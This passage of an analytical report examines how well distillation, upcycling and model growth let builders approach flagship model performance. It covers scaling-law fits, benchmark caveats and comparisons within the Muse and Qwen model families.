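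They first compared this with other forms of distillation, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions.

| Training | What the teacher supplies | Average score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.6 | – |
| Text imitation | text | 17.3 | 4% |
| On-policy, logits | logits | 32.8 | 42% |
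| On-policy, criteria | text | 45.9 | 74% |
| Teacher | – | 56.5 | – |

Text alone thus gave better results than logits. On AIME 2024, it matched the logit method's best score with 1,600 training samples instead of 15,400, and 5.5 hours of training instead of 34.4. The full run cost about $1,500 in API fees. Hong and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how often each signal ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. The criteria scored 0.90, while the probability that the teacher assigned to the student's answer scored 0.35, so the teacher tended to assign higher probabilities to wrong answers than to correct ones. A student that matches those probabilities may be learning to sound like its teacher, much as the imitation models of 2023 did.

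They then used GPT-5.2, through its API, as the teacher. The last column shows results for the untrained student, Qwen3-4B, using its built-in mode of reasoning at length before answering.

| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | GPT-5.2 | Recovered share | Untrained, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 24.2 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 72% | 70.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 58.8 | 67.1 | 82% | 59.6 |
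| HMMT, February 2025 | 10.4 | 31.7 | 43.8 | 64% | 33.3 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 7.1 | 41.7 | 57.5 | 69% | 48.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7 | 36.5 | 78.7 | 2% | 53.6 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 83.3 | 84.9 | 92.8 | 17% | 85.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.2 | 85.3 | 94.4 | 1% | 86.5 |

On the four mathematics competitions, the student gained an average of 34 points. But the untrained student in its reasoning mode beat the trained one on all seven benchmarks. Training on GPT-5.2's outputs apparently taught the student mostly to do what it could already do in reasoning mode. When Hong and colleagues trained the student in its reasoning mode, its average gain in mathematics was 6 points, which still closed 69% of the remaining 9-point gap to GPT-5.2.

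Other results in the study also suggest that GPT-5.2's own solutions mattered less than its marking. The student scored 65.0 on AIME 2024 with the full method, 62.5 when the teacher gave each answer a single overall mark, and 60.8 when the teacher wrote its criteria from the question alone. It scored only 47.1 when the criteria were based on one teacher solution instead of four, perhaps because those criteria penalised other valid approaches. The main comparisons do not include a student trained by reinforcement learning against the known answers, without a teacher. Such a student could show how much of the gain depends on GPT-5.2.

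Two current small models, Qwen3-4B and Muse Glimmer, are already products of distillation, so outsiders who query a flagship to improve a model like these should expect a result closer to the 6-point gain than to the 34-point one.

### Which abilities transfer

Step-by-step reasoning on problems with a definite answer transfers best. It is the only area where several teams, using different teachers and students, have closed most of the gap between student and teacher. A few general habits, such as checking a result or trying another approach, help with many such problems, and as few as 1,000 examples can demonstrate them.

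Results on science questions are mixed because these questions require both reasoning and specialised knowledge. R1's 32-billion-parameter student recovered 58% on GPQA. Better data can raise the score. *DeepDistill* reached 66.3 with another student of that size, though this was still 5 points below R1. Its 72-billion-parameter student scored higher than the smaller one on AIME (79.2) but slightly lower on GPQA (65.7). Hong and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student recovered almost nothing on GPQA when it answered directly and 6% in its reasoning mode, even though they had a separate set of 20,000 science questions for training.

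Factual recall transfers poorly. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, Guha and colleagues' final student scored 10.2, while its starting model scored 12.7. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled, also tend to do worse on knowledge-heavy tasks. A teacher's answer about one fact does not help the student with the next, so the student would have to see the teacher's knowledge item by item. The smaller student may also have less room to store it. In the upcycling experiments, extra experts seemed to help most with facts, so upcycling might supply some of the knowledge that distillation does not transfer.

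There is less evidence about long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. DeepSeek tested its students on mathematics, science and programming problems, but not on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. R1 scored 49.2 on that test, against 42.0 for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the long reasoning that shares its base. On AIME, R1 scored 79.8 and V3 scored 39.2. R1's reasoning training had therefore helped much less with software repairs than with mathematics, which left less for a student to learn. Imitating text is also likely to work poorly for long tasks, because a student that makes a mistake at step 5 has to recover from a situation that may never occur in the teacher's examples, and a task of 100 steps has many more such situations. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that reasoning across many kinds of environment typically takes large-scale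 reinforcement learning. If so, builders would need to construct those environments themselves, whichever teacher they had.

### How benchmarks can flatter a student

Distillation data usually resemble the benchmarks used to test the student. Guha and colleagues used 1.2 million examples, including 850,000 maths problems and 250,000 programming problems, and chose each part of their recipe by its average score on eight benchmarks in maths, programming and science. This is a sensible way to build a reasoning model, but it makes those scores a poor guide to performance on other kinds of task.

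To check for this, they held back four other benchmarks until the end. Three were maths competitions and newer programming problems, much like the tests used for selection. On these, their student clearly beat R1's 7-billion-parameter student, for example by 53.3 to 38.0 on AIME 2025. Their student had not improved at all on the fourth, Humanity's Last Exam.

A student can also recover a smaller share of the gap on newer questions of the same kind. Scores in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* imply that R1's 14-billion-parameter student recovered about 84% of the gap on AIME 2024 but only about 55% on AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek released the student. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that R1 and other reasoning models also scored between 7% and 30% lower on a newly released AIME than on older ones, and suggested that current methods overfit to the older tests.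 But if R1's and the student's scores had fallen equally, the recovered share would have changed much less.

Scores on tests this short depend heavily on chance. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that one reasoning model's scores on AIME 2024 ranged from 60.0 to 80.0 across repeated runs. R1's 32-billion-parameter student would have had a recovered share of 63% if it had scored 60 in a single run, and 100% if it had scored 80. Careful teams average many runs, as Alibaba does by sampling 64 answers to each AIME question.

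The test set-up can affect scores as much as the training does. DeepSeek reports a GPQA score of 49.1 for R1's 7-billion-parameter student, while Guha and colleagues measured 33.2 for the same model. They report that their own student, at 53.7, leads R1's by more than 20 points, but the lead would be under 5 points against DeepSeek's figure. A recovered share is only reliable if the same team measured all three scores in the same way, which is not quite true of the shares calculated above for R1's students.

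### Compute saved, and students that grow first

Distillation itself takes little compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. By the usual formula, training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, plus the compute the teacher uses to generate the text. Epoch AI estimates that R1's own training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as the student's training on those tokens. This comparison excludes the student's pretraining, which Alibaba had already done.

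The compute-equivalent gain depends strongly on the benchmark. Epoch AI finds that R1's students match models with several times their pretraining compute on GPQA, and with hundreds of times or more on MATH. It expects a several-fold gain across a broad range of abilities. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, a fully open model family that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with one-sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of the Olmo 3 recipe, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound. It doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, and it would be surprised if a student a hundredth of its teacher's size had the same broad abilities. It calls this evidence patchy, and of the two figures it relies on, one is about tokens and the other about parameters.

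A larger student might learn more, so outsiders might get better results by enlarging a released model before distilling into it. The experiments in this section all used students at their original size. The closest to a test is Marco-Mini, which was enlarged by upcycling and also trained on a larger model's text, but its builders did not measure the effects of the enlargement and the text separately.

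DeepSeek's student models give some indication of how much extra parameters help. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 14.2 points on AIME and 10.0 on GPQA, while going from 14 to 32 billion added only about 3 points on each. These students were pretrained at their full size, so the same increase would probably help less in a model that outsiders had enlarged after pretraining.

Judging by the earlier experiments, a distillation set of 4 billion tokens is probably too small to repair a model lengthened by the SOLAR recipe or to make upcycled experts usefully different from one another. Outsiders would have to pay for a long stretch of continued pretraining before training on the flagship's outputs could make use of the added parameters.

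## Scaling laws and what they predict at flagship size

Nearly all the controlled experiments so far used models far smaller than a flagship. To estimate what would happen at larger sizes, researchers use scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula that they fit to the losses of many small training runs and then extend to sizes nobody has tested. The most common form comes from a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla:

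loss = A × D^−α + B × N^−β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Fitting the formula gives E and the other four constants. When Liew and colleagues fitted it to dense models of up to about a billion parameters, they got α = 0.088. Training on ten times as many tokens then multiplies the first term by 10^−0.088, or about 0.82. The next tenfold increase removes another 18% of what is left, so each gain takes far more tokens than the last.

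Researchers judge a rebuilding method by fitting one curve to models that start from trained weights or learn from a teacher, and another to models trained from scratch. The curves cross at the training budget where starting from trained weights or learning from a teacher no longer gives an advantage.

### The upcycling law

Liew and colleagues work at SB Intuitions, a Japanese company that has released a large MoE model of its own. They upcycled dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, using eight experts per layer and two per token, as in Mixtral. Their formula for the resulting loss is:

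loss = A × D₁^−α₁ × D₂^−(α₂ − α₃ ln D₁) + B × N^−β + E

D₁ is the number of tokens the dense model trained on, D₂ is the number the upcycled model trained on afterwards, and N is the size of the dense model. The factor D₁^−α₁ reflects the lower initial loss that comes from a better-trained dense model. However, the interaction term, α₃ ln D₁, shrinks the exponent on D₂, so each additional upcycling token helps less if the dense model has already trained for long.

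Their fitted values are A = 16.3, B = 8.53, α₁ = 0.043, α₂ = 0.085, α₃ = 0.000798, β = 0.112 and E = 0.165. Take a dense model with 1 billion parameters that trained on 10 billion tokens. D₁^−α₁ is then 0.372, the exponent on D₂ is 0.0666, and the last two terms add up to 1.002:

upcycled: loss = 6.06 × D₂^−0.0666 + 1.002

For an MoE of the same shape trained from scratch, their fit gives:

from scratch: loss = 32.0 × D^−0.161 + 1.508

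After 1 billion tokens, the upcycled model has a lower loss than the from-scratch model (2.52 versus 2.65). The two are level at 2.34 after 7 billion tokens, and after 20 billion the from-scratch model has the lower loss (2.21 versus 2.25). Each token takes about 1.75 times as much compute in the MoE as in the dense model, so the crossover comes after about 1.2 times the dense model's training compute. Komatsuzaki and colleagues saw the crossover at the same ratio in their experiments.

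The next table repeats the calculation for other dense models. Liew and colleagues' formula had a typical error of 0.015 on runs they had left out of the fit. The last column shows how far the crossover moves if the predicted gap between the two curves is wrong by that amount.

| Dense model | Tokens it trained on | From-scratch MoE overtakes after | With an error of 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10 billion | 7 billion tokens | 5 to 10 billion |
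| 1B | 100 billion | 50 billion tokens | 30 to 100 billion |
| 1B | 1 trillion | never | 400 billion to never |
| 30B | 10 trillion | 600 billion tokens | 240 billion to never |

The last row describes a model of Muse Glimmer's size with an invented but realistic token count. Taken at face value, it means outsiders who upcycled such a model would lose their advantage after spending about a tenth of the compute used to train the dense model. But the two curves are so close together that tiny errors in the loss move the crossing point a lot, and an error of 0.015 in the other direction would mean the outsiders never lost their advantage.

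The "never" in the third row is almost certainly an artefact. Liew and colleagues fitted the two curves separately, and the size term was 0.84 for the upcycled model and 1.34 for the from-scratch one. This gives the upcycled model a lead of 0.5 that no amount of data can remove, even though both models have the same architecture. In *OLMoE*, the upcycled model started from a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, and a from-scratch MoE overtook it after about 600 billion tokens. At that point the formula still puts the upcycled model ahead by 0.024.

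The strength of the interaction is uncertain too. With the values above, using ten times as many upcycling tokens cuts the data term by 14.2% if the dense model was trained on 10 billion tokens and by 13.5% if it was trained on a trillion, so the extra dense training barely reduces the benefit. But in a separate fit to a 0.1-billion-parameter model, α₃ was 0.008, ten times the value above.

Liew and colleagues conclude that, if the dense and upcycled stages are equally long, upcycling beats training from scratch only when each stage is shorter than about 4 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model. This threshold falls as models get larger, to about 0.6 billion tokens at 30 billion parameters. Outsiders don't fit this equal-length case, because the developer's stage may be trillions of tokens long and theirs much shorter. The paper's finding on compute is more useful to them. Someone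 who has no dense model yet should train the final model directly, since training a dense model and upcycling it always gives a worse result for the same total compute. Upcycling can therefore save compute only if someone else has already trained the dense model, or if the dense model was needed anyway.

Even then, larger models need disproportionately more data. For the Llama 2 models, Liew and colleagues estimate that the best number of upcycling tokens grows with the dense model's size to the power of 1.8, so a model twice as large needs about 3.5 times as many. They also tested 4 to 32 experts on dense models of up to 0.2 billion parameters and found that more experts lowered the loss without any visible drawback. Training Glimmer with 39 experts per layer would only slightly exceed the number of experts they tested, but it would exceed the model size more than a hundredfold.

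### Growth and continued pretraining

The same group then tested whether other ways of reusing a model follow the same pattern in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (Liew and Kato, 2025), using over 450 training runs with base models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. In some runs they doubled the model by stacking a second copy of its layers or by widening them. In others they kept the size and continued pretraining on code or mathematics. The upcycling formula fitted all of these better than the alternatives they tried, including versions without the interaction term. Leaving that term out nearly tripled the error for stacking but raised it by only a third for continued pretraining on code, so saturation seems to be a bigger problem for builders who enlarge a model than for those who simply train it further.

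The effect is visible in the raw losses. Liew and Kato stacked a 0.5-billion-parameter model into one of 1 billion, starting from versions that had trained on 9 billion and 74 billion tokens. After 148 billion more tokens, the version with the longer first stage had a loss 0.008 lower. After 258 billion, the difference was 0.004. By then, eight times as much base training gave almost no benefit, though it did no harm.

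The formula predicts that more base training eventually becomes harmful. Its benefit disappears when α₃ ln D₂ equals α₁, which happens after about 4 trillion second-stage tokens with the published values for stacking, 0.003 and 0.087. But α₃ is given to only one significant digit, and values that round to 0.003 would put the reversal anywhere between 60 billion and more than 1,000 trillion tokens. Liew and Kato looked for the reversal by training a stacked 30-million-parameter model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter of the original, but random variation between runs was larger than any difference. Saturation is therefore well supported within the range they tested, but the claim that a less-trained base would end up ahead is not.

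They suggest that a heavily trained model sits in a steep region where small changes to its weights have large effects, which makes further training harder. In support, they found that gradients, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, were larger when they reused longer-trained models. Other measures of steepness showed no clear trend. Starting from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had fallen did not remove the saturation, and outsiders could use such a checkpoint only if the developer had released it.

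Liew and Kato also calculate when training from scratch becomes better than doubling a model by stacking. If both stages are equally long, the threshold is 13 trillion tokens for a base model with 100 billion parameters. Their approximate formula gives about 25 trillion for one with 30 billion. By this estimate, outsiders who doubled Glimmer to 60 billion parameters would do better than if they trained from scratch, unless they trained for longer than almost anyone would.

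*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of widening, gives a much less generous figure. The study assumes that a builder, like the outsiders, has only the released weights and does not know how long the model trained. The researchers multiplied the weights by 0.4, padded the larger tables with zeros and added random noise. This damaged the model at first, but it recovered within a few training steps and ended up better than one widened by a method that preserves the original outputs. Doubling the size was the most reliable increase. Beyond some growth factor, which depended on the method and budget, training from scratch did as well or better, presumably because the old weights then make up so little of the new model that it starts out close to random.

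The head start also wore off with longer training and was most dependable up to about 20 tokens per parameter. A doubled Glimmer would reach that point after 1.2 trillion tokens, a twentieth of what Liew and Kato's formula allows. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the methods, since Du and colleagues also found stacking far better than widening. Still, both groups extrapolate from models of around a billion parameters, and the twentyfold difference between their answers suggests that such fits are a poor guide to a 60-billion-parameter model.

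Bu reports the most optimistic trend. He fitted curves to Llama-style models of 0.25 to 2 billion parameters that grew from zero or one layer, as in his GPT-2 runs. They needed a third to a fifth of the compute of ordinary training, and the saving increased with size, even though he trained them on 50 tokens per parameter. This is consistent with the saturation results because Bu planned the growth in advance, and outsiders who download a finished model cannot.

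### Why released small models are a difficult case

A developer that wanted only the lowest loss for its compute would stop training at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Developers train small models for much longer because the models have to perform well while staying cheap to run. Llama 2 7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly 300 per parameter, and Nemotron-4 15B on 8 trillion, over 500 per parameter. So the released models that outsiders start from are the heavily trained ones that the interaction term penalises.

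The penalty slows further improvement, but the long training also gives outsiders a better starting point. The starting point matters more when the second stage is short, and in all the fits a well-trained base then gives the lower loss. The slower improvement becomes important in a long second stage, which a builder needs to bring a small model to flagship level. Outsiders can expect to get a good model with little compute, but to need more and more compute for each further improvement.

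It is hard to say from these fits how much more, because the billion-parameter base models in both SB Intuitions studies were trained on at most 74 billion tokens, or about 70 per parameter. Most current releases are trained on far more tokens per parameter.

### The distillation law

A teacher might get around this problem by making each token more informative. The largest controlled study of how this scales is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, most of whom work at Apple. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's logits, throughout pretraining. The loss here is the ordinary one, which measures how well the student predicts real text, and not how closely it copies the teacher. Their formula is:

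student loss = L_T + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

where g = L_T^−c₀ × (1 + (L_T ÷ (d₁ × L₀))^(1 ÷ f₁))^(−c₁ × f₁)

L_T is the teacher's loss, N the student's parameters and D its distillation tokens. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining constants are fitted. As N and D grow, the bracket in the first line approaches zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The factor g adjusts for how strong the teacher is relative to the student, and its behaviour changes where L_T ÷ L₀ equals d₁.

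The formula omits the teacher's size and training length because Busbridge and colleagues found that these affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers with equal losses are therefore equally good, even if one is much larger. For outsiders, this means a smaller downloadable model with the same loss as a flagship should teach just as well, at least for predicting web text.

The factor g also accounts for the capacity gap. Using a simplified mathematical model, Busbridge and colleagues proved that a teacher can become too good for its student. The teacher in this model has a limited budget to divide among a list of patterns, and the student can represent only the first part of the list. A larger teacher uses some of its budget on patterns the student cannot represent, which leaves a weaker signal for the patterns it can. In the language experiments, the gap depended on how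 well each model could learn, which was only partly a matter of size.

A flagship may still be a useful teacher. In one set of experiments, students with 198 million parameters did better with every teacher than with ordinary training. Students with 1.82 billion parameters did better only with teachers trained on 10²¹ FLOP, the largest of the four compute budgets tested. Larger students need stronger teachers, and the suitable teachers for a student of Glimmer's size may well be flagships.

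### When ordinary training catches up

With a modest number of tokens, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training. The advantage shrinks as the number of tokens increases, and eventually ordinary training does as well or better. Distillation changes how quickly a student learns, but the best loss the student can reach depends on its size. With unlimited tokens, ordinary training reaches that limit, while distillation reaches it only if the teacher is ideal for the student.

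Busbridge and colleagues found that a student larger than its teacher can outperform the teacher for a while, but that with enough tokens its loss rises again until it matches the teacher's. Outsiders who enlarge a released model and then distil into it for a very long time could have the same problem if the teacher is weaker than the enlarged model could become. Busbridge and colleagues suggest starting with distillation and switching to ordinary training later, but did not test this.

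The budget at which ordinary training catches up with distillation grows with the size of the student, so larger students benefit from a teacher for longer. This trend is more encouraging for outsiders than that of the upcycling threshold, which falls as models grow.

Whether distillation saves compute depends heavily on whether the teacher already exists. Busbridge and colleagues find that if a builder has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training uses compute more efficiently, except at very large budgets, where the two are about equal. If the teacher already exists, the builder only has to run it. In their examples, distillation brings a 500-million-parameter student to a loss of 2.4 with about three-quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and a 10-billion-parameter student to 2.2 with about half. The paper describes these figures as including the compute used to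 train the teacher, but that would contradict its main finding, so they most likely apply to an existing teacher.

Outsiders are in the favourable situation because the developer has already trained the flagship, but running it still takes compute. Training Glimmer takes about 6 × 30 billion, or 180 billion, FLOP per token. Getting logits from Muse Spark Open, whose weights anyone can now download, takes another 2 × 42 billion, or 84 billion. The teacher raises the compute per token by nearly half, so distillation is worthwhile only if it saves more than that.

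A factor of two is useful but small compared with the difference in training compute between a small model and a flagship, which was about tenfold for Llama 2. It is also well below the gains that DeepSeek's students made in mathematics. Those students had finished pretraining and were learning to reason at length, whereas the distillation law covers students learning to predict web text from scratch.

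### How far the extrapolation holds

Glimmer has about 27 times as many parameters as the largest dense model in the upcycling fit, and Muse Spark Open has 120 times as many as the largest MoE. The distillation fit extends further, to 12.6 billion parameters, and its predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, including for models stronger than those used in the fit. But a 1% error on a loss of 2.2 is 0.022, more than a third of the 0.057 advantage that upcycling had over further dense training at equal compute in He and colleagues' test with Nemotron-4 15B. A formula can therefore predict loss well and still be too imprecise to rank two methods.

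The fits also assume that everyone trains on the same kind of text. In the upcycling and growth experiments, both training stages and the from-scratch models used the same web data. A flagship's developer may have much better data, which would lower the flagship's loss curve by an amount that can't be calculated from these formulas. If outsiders used better data than the small model's developer did, their second stage would also improve faster than the fits predict.

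Loss is a limited guide to how well a model does the tasks people use flagships for. Busbridge and colleagues found that scores on simple English tests closely followed the loss. On GSM8K and MMLU, most of their models scored close to chance and improved only slightly as the loss fell, which they attributed to the web text used for training. Liew and colleagues' largest upcycled model averaged 52.9 on seven basic tests, compared with 50.0 for its dense starting model. These models were too weak to show whether halving the compute needed to reach a given loss would also halve the compute needed to reach a given score in advanced mathematics or software repair.

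The distillation law also assumes access to the teacher's logits, which most commercial APIs do not provide. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to hold for students that train on a teacher's text, but they did not test this. Hong and colleagues found that text worked better than logits, which is a reason for doubt, although their results come from on-policy training for mathematics.

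None of these laws includes reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the difference between current flagships and their base models. A law based on pretraining loss would predict the same performance for DeepSeek-V3 and R1, because they share a base model, yet R1 scored about twice as high on AIME 2024. Outsiders could match a flagship's pretraining loss and still face a gap of that size. They could also close much of the gap without lowering their own model's pretraining loss, as models distilled from R1 did in mathematics.

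## Model families in which the flagship can be compared with its smaller relatives

The fitted laws disagree widely even about a model of 60 billion parameters, so evidence from real flagships is useful. In a few families, outsiders can test both the flagship and a smaller model from the same developer. The difference between their scores is the gap that a rebuild would have to close. In some of these families, the developer distilled the smaller model from the flagship. Developers can read their own model's logits and full reasoning, query it as often as they like and reuse its training data, so these smaller models show what a very well-placed distiller achieved at that size.

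Outsiders could still do better than the released small model, because its developer may have stopped training early or built it for one kind of use. It is also hard to tell how much training with a teacher model helped, because developers rarely publish scores for the same small model trained without one.

### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark

Glimmer was distilled from Muse Spark, but its model card doesn't specify the form of distillation or the version of the teacher. The version matters because Meta has updated Muse Spark several times. Meta released the first version in April 2026 and version 1.2 in August. Muse Spark Open, the version anyone can download, is version 1.2 with extra safety training, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

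The table compares Glimmer with Muse Spark on nine benchmarks. It also includes two rivals of about Glimmer's size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, as a rough substitute for a Glimmer trained without Muse Spark. The scores for Glimmer and the rivals come from Meta's model card. Those for Muse Spark Open are Meta's own results, as listed in Aleinikov's *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (2026). The April version's scores on MMMU Pro and SWE-bench Verified come from VentureBeat and Codesota's *Muse Spark*. Its other scores come from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as reported in Design for Online's *Muse Spark*.

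| Benchmark | Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Muse Spark | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 | 76.4 | Open |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 | 89.2 | Open |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 22.0 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 39.9 | April |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 43.6 | 43.4 | 39.8 | 51.5 | April |
| MMMU Pro (questions with images) | 74 | 73 | 75 | 80.4 | April |
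| GPQA Diamond | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 88.4 | April |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.0 | 66.6 | 77.2 | 77.4 | April |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 77.0 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 | April |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 80.0 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 69.7 | April |

Glimmer comes within 1.4 points of the April model on software repairs and beats it by 10 points on long documents. It trails by 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, and it is 25 points behind Muse Spark Open on command-line tasks.

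Part of the explanation is that the April model was weak in some of the areas where Glimmer does well. *Life After Llama* reports that the April model led on some health and multimodal benchmarks but fell short in coding and agentic work. Glimmer's match on SWE-bench Verified is therefore in one of the April model's weaker areas. Meta may also have used a later, stronger version as the teacher, which would help explain the result on long documents.

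Comparing Glimmer with its rivals suggests an even smaller benefit from the teacher. Glimmer beats both rivals clearly on tool use and long documents, and narrowly on SciCode and IFBench. On tool use, Glimmer covered 49% of the distance to Muse Spark Open if Qwen3.6-27B stands in for the missing starting model, or 61% if Gemma does. But it scores below both rivals on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, so there is no sign that having Muse Spark as a teacher helped on those tests. The rivals may have had teachers of their own, so this comparison is between Meta's recipe and two others, and is only weak evidence about distillation in general.

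Distilled students were also short of factual knowledge in the experiments with outside teachers. Limited access to the teacher could have explained that, but Meta had no such limits, and its student, Glimmer, still has no more factual knowledge than other models of its size. A likelier cause is that Glimmer has too few parameters to store as many facts as Muse Spark Open, which has 28 times as many parameters in total. However, Meta built Glimmer for agentic work on consumer hardware and may not have tried very hard to transfer knowledge.

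### How much the test set-up changes the scores

Agentic benchmarks need a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs each step. Meta tested Glimmer on Terminal-Bench with the Terminus 2 harness. For the Muse Spark Open comparison, it ran competitors in its own harness. Aleinikov points out that the developers of GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, report higher Terminal-Bench scores for their models than Meta does. Meta also labels Glimmer's MCP-Atlas result "Public", so that result may cover only part of the tasks.

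Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team have both published scores for Qwen3.6-27B, which give an idea of how large these effects can be. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, Meta reports 75.6 and Qwen reports 63.9. On OmniDocBench, which tests reading documents, Meta's score is lower, at 77.8 compared with Qwen's 89.4. On GPQA and Terminal-Bench, the two differ by about 3 points. So a 5-point gap between two model cards means very little, and even a 10-point gap is doubtful for some tests. In the Muse table, only the gaps on Terminal-Bench, MCP-Atlas and Humanity's Last Exam are well above 10 points.

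Running several requests at once can also distort outsiders' own tests of Glimmer. In the software that Meta recommends for home computers, parallel requests share one context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once. Four requests sharing a window of 131,072 tokens get 32,768 each. Glimmer reasons at length, and if it runs out of space it returns no answer. Meta warns that the test then counts this as a wrong answer, with no explanation in the logs. A builder who made this mistake with the original model but not the rebuilt one would measure a false improvement.

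Safety training is a smaller complication. Muse Spark Open came out after version 1.3, and some observers suspected that its extra training had damaged it. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it much more likely that Meta started from version 1.2, in which case the safety training lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's combined index by about one point. Aleinikov sums up the safety results as fewer jailbreaks but more refusals. The downloadable model's results therefore slightly underestimate those of the model Meta was selling.

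However, scores on the combined index cannot be compared across dates. Design for Online gives the April model 52.2, and Aleinikov gives Muse Spark Open 39. A later version is unlikely to be that much worse, so Artificial Analysis almost certainly changed the scale in between.

### Muse Wonder, the tier above

Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full now rank above Muse Spark. On 17 October, two days after the release of Muse Spark Open, Lambert still described both Wonder models as closed.

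Outsiders who want to approximate Muse Wonder can therefore start from Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter relative, instead of a 30-billion-parameter one. Aleinikov estimates that just running it takes at least 700 gigabytes of graphics memory, even with its weights compressed to about four bits each.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full as each reasons for different lengths of time. At each setting, Meta measured the model's average scores on familiar tasks, which resembled those targeted in post-training, and on unfamiliar tasks, which had not been targeted. Both models improved on unfamiliar tasks as they improved on familiar ones. But at the same score on familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar ones than Muse Spark's trend would predict, a difference that benchmark scores on familiar tasks alone can miss.

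Meta explains this by saying that Muse Wonder has a larger and stronger base model, so what it learns in post-training generalizes better. If that is right, outsiders who trained Muse Spark Open until it matched Muse Wonder on popular benchmarks would still have a worse model for everything else, and a recovered share calculated from those benchmarks would be too high. I would not put much weight on one chart, because Meta chose both groups of tasks and the two models also differ in their reinforcement learning. But the chart does fit Gudibande and colleagues' earlier finding that imitation could not make up for a weaker base model.

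### Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba kept the weights of its largest tier, Max, closed until August 2026, when it released those of Qwen3.8-Max. The downloadable version handles only text and always reasons before answering. Only the paid hosted version accepts images and has built-in tools. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model, accepts images and video, but outsiders can compare the two sets of weights only on text.

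This comparison is cleaner than the one within the Muse family because the same team tested both models in the same month. The team ran both in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on the four software benchmarks in the table. The table omits Terminal-Bench, for which the team used different harnesses. It also includes the previous 27B model, Qwen3.6-27B, and the previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, whose weights Alibaba withheld. The last column shows how much of the score gap between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-Max the new 27B model closed.

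| Benchmark | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 53.5 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 67.7 | 58% |
| NL2Repo-Bench (whole code repositories) | 36.2 | 42.3 | 47.2 | 55.9 | 31% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 13.3 | 42.2 | 21.6 | 56.6 | 67% |
| QwenSWEBench (software engineering) | 49.3 | 79.0 | 63.4 | 80.7 | 95% |
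| CoWorkBench (office work) | 61.0 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 74.8 | 70% |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 21.8 | 33.4 | 31.3 | 53.4 | 37% |
| Agents' Last Exam (tasks passed) | 10.6 | 20.4 | 11.8 | 27.0 | 60% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 69.1 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 82.8 | 76% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.8 | 89.2 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24.0 | 30.8 | 41.4 | 43.6 | 35% |

Adding up the points from all ten benchmarks gives 59%, or 51% without QwenSWEBench and CoWorkBench, which Alibaba built itself. On QwenSWEBench, the 27B model appears to have caught up with a flagship that has 89 times as many parameters, trailing it by less than 2 points, but it trails by 14 points on DeepSWE, an outside benchmark of similar work.

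The new 27B model is no larger than the old one, so roughly half of the old gap was due to training, not size. Outsiders might make some of the same progress with a released model if they could find out what Alibaba changed. The remaining gap is largest on long professional tasks, where the 27B model trails by 20 points, followed by software engineering and expert knowledge.

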